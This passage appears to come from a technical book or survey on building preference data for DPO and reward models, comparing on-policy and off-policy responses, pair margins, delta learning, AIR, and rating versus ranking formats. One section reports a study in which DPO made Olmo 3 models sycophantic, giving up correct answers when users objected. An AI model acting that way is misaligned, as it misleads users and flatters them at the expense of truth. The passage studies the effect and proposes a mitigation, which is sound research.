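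| Starting point | Off-policy round | On-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| The same after an off-policy round | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| The same after an on-policy round | +2.32 | +10.48 |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT only | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| The same after an off-policy round | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| The same after an on-policy round | +8.52 | +5.46 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.16 | −1.60 |
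| The same after an off-policy round | +0.47 | −1.05 |
| The same after an on-policy round | +1.52 | +1.34 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, then more from its own after a round of off-policy training. Phi-2 always did better with off-policy data, but its win rates stayed between 4% and 7%, and the differences were small compared with the sampling error on the benchmark's 805 prompts.

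Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. A model needs diverse responses at first and high-quality ones once it has learned the basic preferences. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. When used first, the Llama-3 responses produced a gain of 5.41 points, less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After an off-policy round, they added 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 for UltraFeedback. Zephyr's own responses produced an even larger gain, so quality does not fully explain the advantage of on-policy data.

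The paper also proposes a rule for telling which stage a model is in. The developer has the preference model compare on-policy and off-policy responses to the same prompts, then uses whichever source wins more often. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons, the untrained Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The rule failed for one of the nine starting points in the table. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but off-policy data still helped it more. In practice, the rule amounts to training on the responses that the labeling model prefers, which is a simpler idea than a theory of stages.

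Wang and colleagues found a similar split with a much stronger outside source, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its responses were clearly better training data than on-policy ones for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They call this model "Mistral-Base", but it had already been through SFT, so the result doesn't apply to a model that has only been pre-trained. For models that their developers had already tuned thoroughly, on-policy data usually worked better, though often by a small margin, and the two sources performed almost equally for the small Gemma-2-2B.

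| Model and prompts | Source of off-policy responses | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, UltraFeedback | Athene-70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 50.7 | 50.4 |

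These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma-2-9B started at 47.9, so when Qwen wrote the off-policy responses to UltraFeedback prompts, either on-policy or off-policy data alone produced most of the improvement. Replacing Qwen with Athene, a model of similar size, lowered the win rate by more than eight points. The choice of outside model can therefore matter more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy data.

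The evidence from the two papers is less varied than it seems. Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so the clearest wins for off-policy data come from two versions of one model. Both papers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. On-policy data led by 6.3 points when the alternative was UltraFeedback's older responses and by 1.2 when the alternative came from Qwen2.5-72B. The papers' use of different reward models for labelling may explain some of the difference, but a stronger outside source would be expected to narrow the gap.

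The training method matters too. Sun and colleagues repeated their experiment with SLiC-HF, another way of training directly on pairs. For Llama-3, adding an on-policy round after an off-policy one had raised the win rate by 12.84 points under DPO, but under SLiC-HF it lowered the win rate from 28.88 to 12.66.

Mixing the sources may work better than choosing one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* added on-policy rejected responses to off-policy data. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share did no better. With low-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the win rate only from 25.8 to 27.7. The mixture also lowered the TruthfulQA score by about two points in the high-quality case.

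Wang and colleagues mixed the sources within a single response. The stronger model writes the first few tokens, usually two to eight, and the model in training finishes the text. A landlord letter might open with Qwen's "I am writing to" and continue in Gemma's own words. This raised Gemma-2-9B's win rate from 68.4 to 71.9, and from 56.8 to 60.8 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The responses scored almost as well as Qwen's while remaining nearly as probable as Gemma's own. However, the team tuned the learning rate and prefix length for its own method but took the on-policy baseline's settings from earlier work, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

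On-policy sampling has been tested, with conflicting results. A developer with a well-tuned model has good reason to start with that model's own responses. If the model has only been through SFT, it is worth running a quick check of which pool of responses the judge prefers before any training.

### Chosen quality against the size of the gap

A wider margin usually comes with a better chosen response, so their effects are hard to separate. If a developer samples more letters and pairs the best with the worst, both the gap and the quality of the best letter increase. The tiered experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* have this problem. The table gives their AlpacaEval win rates, averaged over three random seeds. The SFT model started at 12.7.

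| Chosen / rejected tier | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowers performance by 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowers it by 10.7. Both changes narrow the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the size of that gap cannot explain why the second change does more harm.

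A further experiment separately varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. In one of the wider-gap comparisons, the average gap more than tripled, from 1.34 to 4.51 on the reward model's scale, and the win rate rose from 28.4% to 29.2%.

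The advantage of good chosen responses is less consistent on other tests. On Open Assistant 2, every version of the data lowered the IFEval score below the SFT model's 74.3, and the best version scored 72.3. The same reward model defined quality throughout, so a "better" response is one that received a higher score from that model.

If DPO's gains come mostly from the chosen responses, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those responses alone should perform nearly as well. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones. For small β, its gradient is close to that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6 and SFT reached 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 for online DPO and 18.7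 for SFT.

### When both responses are weak

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that learning from the difference between two responses can improve a model that already writes better than either of them. A small experiment illustrates this using the number of bold section headings per response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, because the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

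That result matches the dated-letter example, but it is also a warning, because 81 headings are more than readers want. The main experiment used more useful qualities. The researchers started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and kept the original Tülu 3 prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, and no judge checked which was better. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks and lists AlpacaEval 2 separately.

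| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The original data used responses from much larger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgments. GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average, against 3.98 for those from the 3B Qwen model. Yet training on the weaker pairs worked as well as training on the original data. When GPT-4o relabeled the weaker pairs, it preferred the bigger model's response 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also worked with a different SFT model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 after training on the weaker pairs and 54.8 after training on the original OLMo 2 data.

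The team then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets, which preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model, made the model worse than the SFT model. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, so the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

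These findings may be compatible with those on chosen quality. The delta learning experiments also found that quality matters when the chosen responses are much weaker than the model being trained, but the benefit levelled off once they came from a model about as good. If UltraFeedback's lower tiers fall below that level, both results can hold. The choice of benchmark also matters. Between the weakest and strongest Qwen pairs above, the 11-benchmark average differs by 4.1 points and AlpacaEval by 20.3, so an experiment that reports mainly AlpacaEval will make response quality look more important than one that reports a broad average.

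### Better generators without enough contrast

The Allen Institute for AI ran into this problem when it updated an older recipe for Olmo 3, its family of open models. It replaced the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the responses. The new data was no better than the previous generation's preference data and sometimes made the model worse. The team suspected that nearly all the new responses were good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected ones.

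They then deliberately made the rejected responses worse by including at least one response from a weak model for every prompt and rejecting the lowest-rated response. Training on these pairs clearly worked better than training on the older data. Results improved further when they added pairs built by the delta learning recipe, in which the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

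An experiment on the reasoning version of Olmo 3 isolated the effect of the rejected responses. The 7B SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with much weaker ones, raised it to 72.9. However, DPO lowered the model's IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* instead found a near tie between SFT and DPO, because its chosen responses were good enough for the model to improve by copying them. The Olmo 3 SFT model had already learned from stronger examples, so it could improve only by learning from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

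Pairing a large model's response with a small model's for contrast also teaches the model being trained to write at length, because larger models write longer answers. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the Olmo 3 team kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This limit helped the model after the later stage of reinforcement learning.

Several controlled comparisons therefore support pairing responses that differ in quality, but the evidence conflicts on whether a wider margin is always better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites work on both sides, including experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. Xiao and colleagues (2025) got their best results when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, rather than the lowest of all. This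 finding matters only when a developer samples many responses. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five responses lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the worst of a hundred about 2.5. The worst of five landlord letters will therefore rarely score too low to use as the rejected response.

### What makes a pair difficult

Some researchers recommend training on difficult examples and others recommend clear ones, but they measure difficulty in different ways.

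| Work | What counts as difficult | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A small implicit reward gap between the two responses | The most difficult 10% beat a random 10% |
| *AIR*, prompts | Similar scores for different models' responses to one prompt | Prompts with similar scores did best |
| *AIR*, pairs | A small difference between an AI judge's two scores | A moderate difference did best |
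| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | A small gap between a separate reward model's two scores | Slightly worse, with the chosen response fixed |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Two generating models of similar average quality | Worse, until the gap reached about 0.55 |

An implicit reward gap shows what a language model has already learned, while a gap from a reward model or judge shows how much the responses differ in quality. If response A is plainly better than response B but the model in training does not yet favour it, the pair is easy by the judge's measure but difficult by the implicit gap. Such pairs are probably the most useful, because the label is reliable and the model still has something to learn from them.

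A pair that is difficult by both measures is riskier. The two letters may be equally good, which makes the label nearly random. A reversed gap can also indicate a labelling error, so some cleaning methods remove such pairs.

The two rules in *AIR* are also compatible, although the prompt rule favours similar scores and the pair rule favours a difference. The judge scores each response from 0 to 9, and a prompt counts as low-variance if the variance of its five scores is at most 1.5. For example, scores of 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 have a variance of about 1, but the best and worst differ by three points. The prompt rule excludes cases where some models fail completely, and the pair rule then picks two responses with a visible difference.

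None of these experiments tests two definitions of difficulty on the same pairs, so they can't show which definition predicts a pair's value. Until an experiment makes that comparison, the evidence on selecting pairs by difficulty will remain conflicting.

### AIR, one step at a time

Unlike most studies, *AIR* tests several steps of the pipeline in the same setting. It varies annotation (how the judge scores responses), instructions (which prompts to keep) and response pairs (which two responses to compare). Every experiment trains the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with a single pass of DPO. Each uses 30,000 pairs, except the final combined run, which uses about 14,000. For each prompt, the judge scores four on-policy responses and four from other models, drawn from a pool of 17 models in total. Six benchmarks measure the result: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2, WildBench, LiveBench and the Eurus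 suite of tests.

The annotation experiments compared different ways of asking Llama-3.1-70B to judge. These averages leave out AlpacaEval and cover the other five benchmarks.

| How the judge scored responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One response at a time | 43.45 |
| Two at a time | 41.47 |
| Two at a time, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two at a time, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
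| Two at a time, with an explanation and detailed guidelines | 40.33 |

Scoring responses one at a time beat scoring them in pairs by 1.98 points. Nearly half of that lead comes from MT-Bench, where a 0.47-point difference on a ten-point scale becomes 4.7 points after rescaling. Even the worst method gained 6.3 points over the SFT model, so having preference data at all mattered about twice as much as how the judge produced it.

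Simpler methods also did better in the other annotation tests. Using the judge's most likely score worked better than averaging five sampled scores (by 1.9 points) or weighting scores by their probability (by 1.4 points). Llama-3.1-70B also produced better training data than a specialised reward model (by 1.4 points), despite scoring lower on RewardBench (84.0 against 94.3). Accuracy on a reward-model benchmark again did not predict downstream performance.

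In the prompt experiments, low-variance prompts beat higher-variance ones by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They also did better than prompts an AI model picked for quality. Adding earlier conversation turns to the prompts helped only on the second turn of MT-Bench.

For response pairs, *AIR* recommends a score difference of two or three points, absolute scores of at least 8, and a mixture of on-policy and off-policy responses. The first two recommendations conflict if both responses must meet the threshold, because the scale ends at 9 and two scores of 8 or more can differ by only one point. A developer has to apply the threshold to the chosen response alone or accept a smaller difference.

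Applied one after another, the improvements raised the six-benchmark average by 5.31 points over ordinary preference data.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Simpler annotation | 1.78 |
| Low-variance prompts | 1.07 |
| Better response pairs | 2.46 |

The choice of response pairs contributed the most, 2.46 points, but it bundles three rules together, so it is unclear how much came from the margin. *AIR* treats the fact that the gains add up to the total as evidence that each component contributes independently, but gains measured one after another always add up this way. Showing independence would require trying the changes in different orders or testing all eight combinations of the three. *AIR*, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and most of the delta learning experiments also start from the same Tülu 3 8B SFT model, so much of what researchers know about margins comes from one model.

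### A side effect that capability tests miss

All the experiments so far score the trained model mainly on how well it answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3. They asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected with lines ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched from its correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over 11 such objections.

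The rate for the 7B Olmo 3 model rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not lower it. To find the cause, the researchers trained separately on the two main parts of the preference data, each with 125,000 pairs. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the increase. The delta learning pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, more than the full dataset did.

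This behaviour depends heavily on the difference between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses, much as the share of dated letters did. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Reversing the labels on the same pairs lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%. The researchers also trained 15 models on data from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for about 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other contrastive training methods produced at least as much as DPO.

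The landlord arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the training data hardly contains the situation being tested. A rater reading the pairs would have no reason to expect the result. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. A text search found 11 in which the user makes a factual correction, and none of those shows a model abandoning a correct answer. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time.

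Filtering also had little effect, even when the researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method had linked to the behaviour. Random samples of about 75,000 delta learning pairs were enough to reproduce the full DPO model's rate of the behaviour. Many pairs seem to contribute a little to it, so there is no small group of bad examples to delete.

The finding covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy, but it also held for a second model. The official Tülu 3 8B model, whose preference data contained responses from a varied pool of generators judged by GPT-4o, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the sycophancy rate rose to more than double its SFT level.

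A capability test can easily miss such a change. The sycophancy test uses only questions that the model answers correctly at first, so the model's MMLU score can stay the same while it becomes much easier to talk out of the right answer. In the delta learning experiments, the small-model pairs and the original Tülu 3 data led to similar average scores, 63.4 and 63.0. Those pairs came from smaller Qwen2.5 models, so they may not have had the same side effect, but the averages could not have revealed it. Blank and colleagues suggest using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, which is easier with a varied pool of generators. A developer can measure those rates before generating any pairs by running a few thousand short conversations with each candidate model.

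## How raters are asked: rankings, ratings and instructions

Once the developer has two letters to the landlord, a rater's judgment of them depends partly on what the rater is asked. Rankings order the responses, while ratings score each one separately. Lambert calls the choice between them the largest decision in collecting preference data. Most developers train on rankings because they believe people compare responses more reliably than they rate them.

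### The same opinions in different formats

Suppose one rater thinks letter A is good and letter B is poor. Another thinks both are good but very slightly prefers B. The table shows how each format records these two opinions.

| Question | First rater | Second rater | Resulting training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A | B | Two pairs that cancel out |
| Which is better, or are they equal? | A | Equal | One pair favouring A, if the developer drops ties |
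| Which is better, and by how much, from 1 to 3? | A by 3 | B by 1 | Two opposed pairs, which can carry different weights |
| How good is each, from 1 to 5? | A 4, B 2 | A 4, B 4 | Average scores of 4 for A and 3 for B |
| Is each one acceptable? | Only A | Both | Two acceptances for A, one for B |

With a forced choice, the model learns that the letters are equally good. If the developer weights each pair by the strength of the preference, the loss is lowest when A wins with probability 3/4, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 in A's favour. If the developer reduces the strengths to binary labels, the model again learns that the letters are equal. With ratings, the developer can train a reward model directly by regression on the scores or convert the scores into pairs. The second rater's scores would produce no pair because they are equal.

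### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief directly. They had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in both formats at different times, with two students per pair. In one format, the students scored single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked one of the two responses or neither, and marked the difference as small or large. The table uses weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two labels are close but not identical.

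| Agreement between two raters | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, direction only | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same answer (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite answers | 14% | 19% |

The direction-only row is the fairest comparison because the full scales measure different things, and its gap of 0.02 could be due to chance. Separate ratings often end in a tie, so direct comparison produced both more exact matches and more contradictions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise data is better, but they did not train a model on either version.

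Individual students also often answered differently in the two formats, expressing the same preference in both only 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time. Most pairs that sharply divided raters in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, but people are also inconsistent within a single format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them.

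The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that human ratings and rankings favoured opposite responses in 14.2% of 500 comparisons, close to the 12% among the students. The two formats matched in only 40.6% of comparisons, but most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

The better argument for comparisons is that they detect smaller differences than ratings do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses and then compare them. When the responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record that one good response is slightly better than another.

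Some researchers doubt that either format reliably captures a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped raters' recorded choices, and the raters did not notice. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard metrics.

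### Which format trains a better model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* used both its helpfulness ratings and its comparisons to train reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Regression on the ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The standard Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons scored 91.5, and a version that used preference strength scored 92.7. The paper concluded that the format matters little if the training uses all the information in the labels. It also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

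Combining the formats worked best. Training the ratings model further on the comparisons raised its score to 93.7, while training it further on pairs derived from the ratings left it at 92.9. The comparisons therefore helped, but the gain could have come from collecting a second set of judgments rather than from the format. A second round of ratings would have been a useful control.

Bansal, Dang and Grover tested how the feedback format affects a model's responses. They collected ratings and rankings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained a reward model on each, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. Human judges then compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model.

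When the judges compared responses directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the rankings model and to 39.2% with the ratings model. When they rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the rankings model and 5.0 with the ratings model, so rankings did better only when the evaluation also used rankings. The rankings cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150, so the same budget would have bought about four times as many ratings.

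In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five-point, three-point and binary rating scales. They collected toxicity ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven models with DPO. The estimated reduction in toxicity was 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with binary ones.

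Raters used only the five-point scale, however. The researchers made the three-point and binary versions by merging points on it, and the binary version also dropped every neutral rating. More than half of the difference between the five-point and binary results appears in the step from three points to two, so some of the gap may come from losing data. The experiment shows that discarding detail after collection worsens results, but raters might answer a yes-or-no question differently.

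Tests comparing ratings with rankings give conflicting results. For AI judges, *AIR* favoured scoring responses one at a time, but that finding may not apply to human raters.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice between two responses always produces a loser, even when both are acceptable. To measure how often this might happen, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked raters whether each response was acceptable. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three raters judged each of the three responses to a prompt, and 625 of the 963 judgments (65%) were "acceptable".

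On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the raters. A method that keeps only one winner would discard the other acceptable responses. Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

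In the study, 79% of prompts had two or more majority-accepted responses. The share would have been about 80% if every judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", so the high count is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. The result does show that a forced choice would often have rejected an acceptable response, but the researchers trained no model, so they didn't test whether this harms training. A rejected response in a preference pair only has to be worse than the chosen one, so it can still be acceptable.

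Allowing ties is a simpler way to record that two responses are about equally good. Raters chose a tie in 20% of the students' comparisons and 31% of those in *Peering Through Preferences*. *HelpSteer2-Preference* forbade ties to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Even so, 22% of its tasks had an average preference that rounded to zero because the raters disagreed, and it left those tasks out of training. Forbidding ties had turned some of the raters' indecision into disagreement between them. None of these experiments compared models trained on labels collected with and without a tie option.

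### Using the strength of a preference

A label that records strength can change the loss in two ways. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let m be the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss with Llama 2 in 2023, and the *HelpSteer2-Preference* team proposed the scaled loss as an alternative:

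$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss requires a wider gap between the two responses' reward scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives pairs with stronger preferences more weight, so a "much better" pair counts exactly as if it appeared in the data three times. For a pair marked "much better", the table compares both losses with the standard loss.

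| Model's gap Δ | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (right, but by less) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high even when the model ranks the pair correctly, while the scaled loss mainly penalizes serious mistakes. The team trained reward models with each loss, both from scratch and starting from the ratings model, and also adapted the three losses to DPO.

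| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, from ratings model | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

In both settings, reward models trained with the scaled loss scored about one point higher on RewardBench than those trained with the standard loss. The margin loss improved scores little or not at all, although Meta had found in a comparison for Llama 2 that it made reward models slightly more accurate. After DPO, the differences in AlpacaEval scores were well within the margin of error, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Strength labels may therefore help a reward model without making a detectable difference to a language model trained directly on the pairs.

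The team suggests that the scaled loss also limits the damage from labelling errors, because raters make more mistakes on slight preferences and those pairs get less weight. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this. Participants chose the same side again in 34 of 46 "much better" cases (74%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (59%), though with only ten people, a difference of that size could be chance. However, under the scaled loss, a rater who marks the wrong letter "much better" does three times as much damage.

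*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor dataset, adopted the scaled loss based on the team's comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell also tested preference strength as an offset in the DPO loss. Researchers have tested strength labels several times, but the results conflict because the benefit depends on the loss, the dataset and the measure.

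### Instructions, interface and order

Many choices about how to instruct raters rest on practitioners' judgment. Developers and data vendors agree on using long instruction documents that set priorities and cover unusual cases, but the value of these documents is hard to infer from finished datasets. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, and their student raters' comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.43. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave paid raters guidelines with worked examples and reported a weighted kappa of 0.49 before filtering. The tasks, raters and scales all differed, so these figures cannot show how the guidelines affected agreement.

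The *HelpSteer2-Preference* raters also had to explain each choice in writing. An AI model classified only 5.9% of the explanations as discussing style, such as friendliness or humour, and the team credits its guidelines for keeping raters focused on substance. However, the team had no comparison group working without the guidelines, and raters may not mention style even when it sways them. A reward model trained to write the explanations before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, against 90.0 for one trained only to choose. That experiment did not test whether writing explanations makes raters more careful.

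Lambert describes interface design as more art than science. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. The medium could also matter. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that many projects convert text preference data into speech, assuming the preferences will carry over, but treats whether they do as an open question.

The order of the responses can also bias raters, and two datasets allow a rough check. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The students chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. In both datasets, the separate ratings favoured the same position as the comparisons. The students rated each response on its own, where position could have little influence, so their preference for the first response probably reflects a real difference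 in quality. The cause is less clear in *HelpSteer2-Preference* because its raters saw both responses while scoring them. Randomising the order for each rater would prevent a consistent bias and take almost no effort.

Another open question is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert credits the question to John Schulman, one of the researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI. One reason to use someone else is that prompt writers may reward responses for flattering or agreeing with them. But a conversation with several turns usually continues from the preferred response, so the prompt writer has to choose a response at each turn before writing the next prompt.

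For personal requests, an outsider may also lack the knowledge to judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair used stored facts about the person. An AI judge that could see those facts predicted the users' clear preferences with only 59.6% accuracy, and it favoured the personalised responses more often than the users did. The study had no human outsiders, so it doesn't show whether another person would have done better.

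### Comparing responses to different prompts

Nearly all preference data compares two responses to the same prompt, but raters could also compare responses to different prompts, for example by judging whether a letter to a landlord does its job better than a chilli recipe. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward models don't need the prompts to match and may learn more when they differ.

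Their argument assumes that raters make fewer mistakes when the quality gap is larger. If r is the true quality of a response, a rater labels a pair correctly with probability σ(β|r₁ − r₂|), where β measures the rater's skill. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt follows a bell curve with variance s², and average quality varies between prompts with variance t². The variance of the gap is then

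$$\text{same prompt: } 2s^2\qquad\qquad \text{different prompts: } 2s^2+2t^2$$

Pairs from different prompts therefore have wider gaps on average. When β and s are both 1, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If t is also 1, they label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

Sun, Shen and Ton tested comparisons between responses to different prompts in simulation, with existing reward models in place of human raters. They trained new reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs, used them to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured the quality of the chosen responses with the original reward models. Cross-prompt pairs gave better results than same-prompt pairs across two datasets and six language models. The benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.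 A developer who already selects pairs with a clear gap in quality would therefore gain less.

A cross-prompt comparison was no harder for the simulated raters than a same-prompt one with the same quality gap, but it may be harder for people. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 human comparisons of both kinds. Raters agreed 69% of the time when comparing summaries of the same Reddit post and 62% of the time when the summaries were of different posts. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the figures were 70.1% and 68.8%. Under the theory, agreement should be higher for cross-prompt comparisons, although agreement is not the same as accuracy.

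Comparing responses to different prompts can still reveal differences in quality that comparing responses to the same prompt misses. In one example, a rater rejected two responses, each in favour of a better response to the same prompt. One suggested that an itchy dog might need a bath, and the other refused to help with a chilli recipe. When the two were compared with each other, the dog advice won because it at least answered the question.

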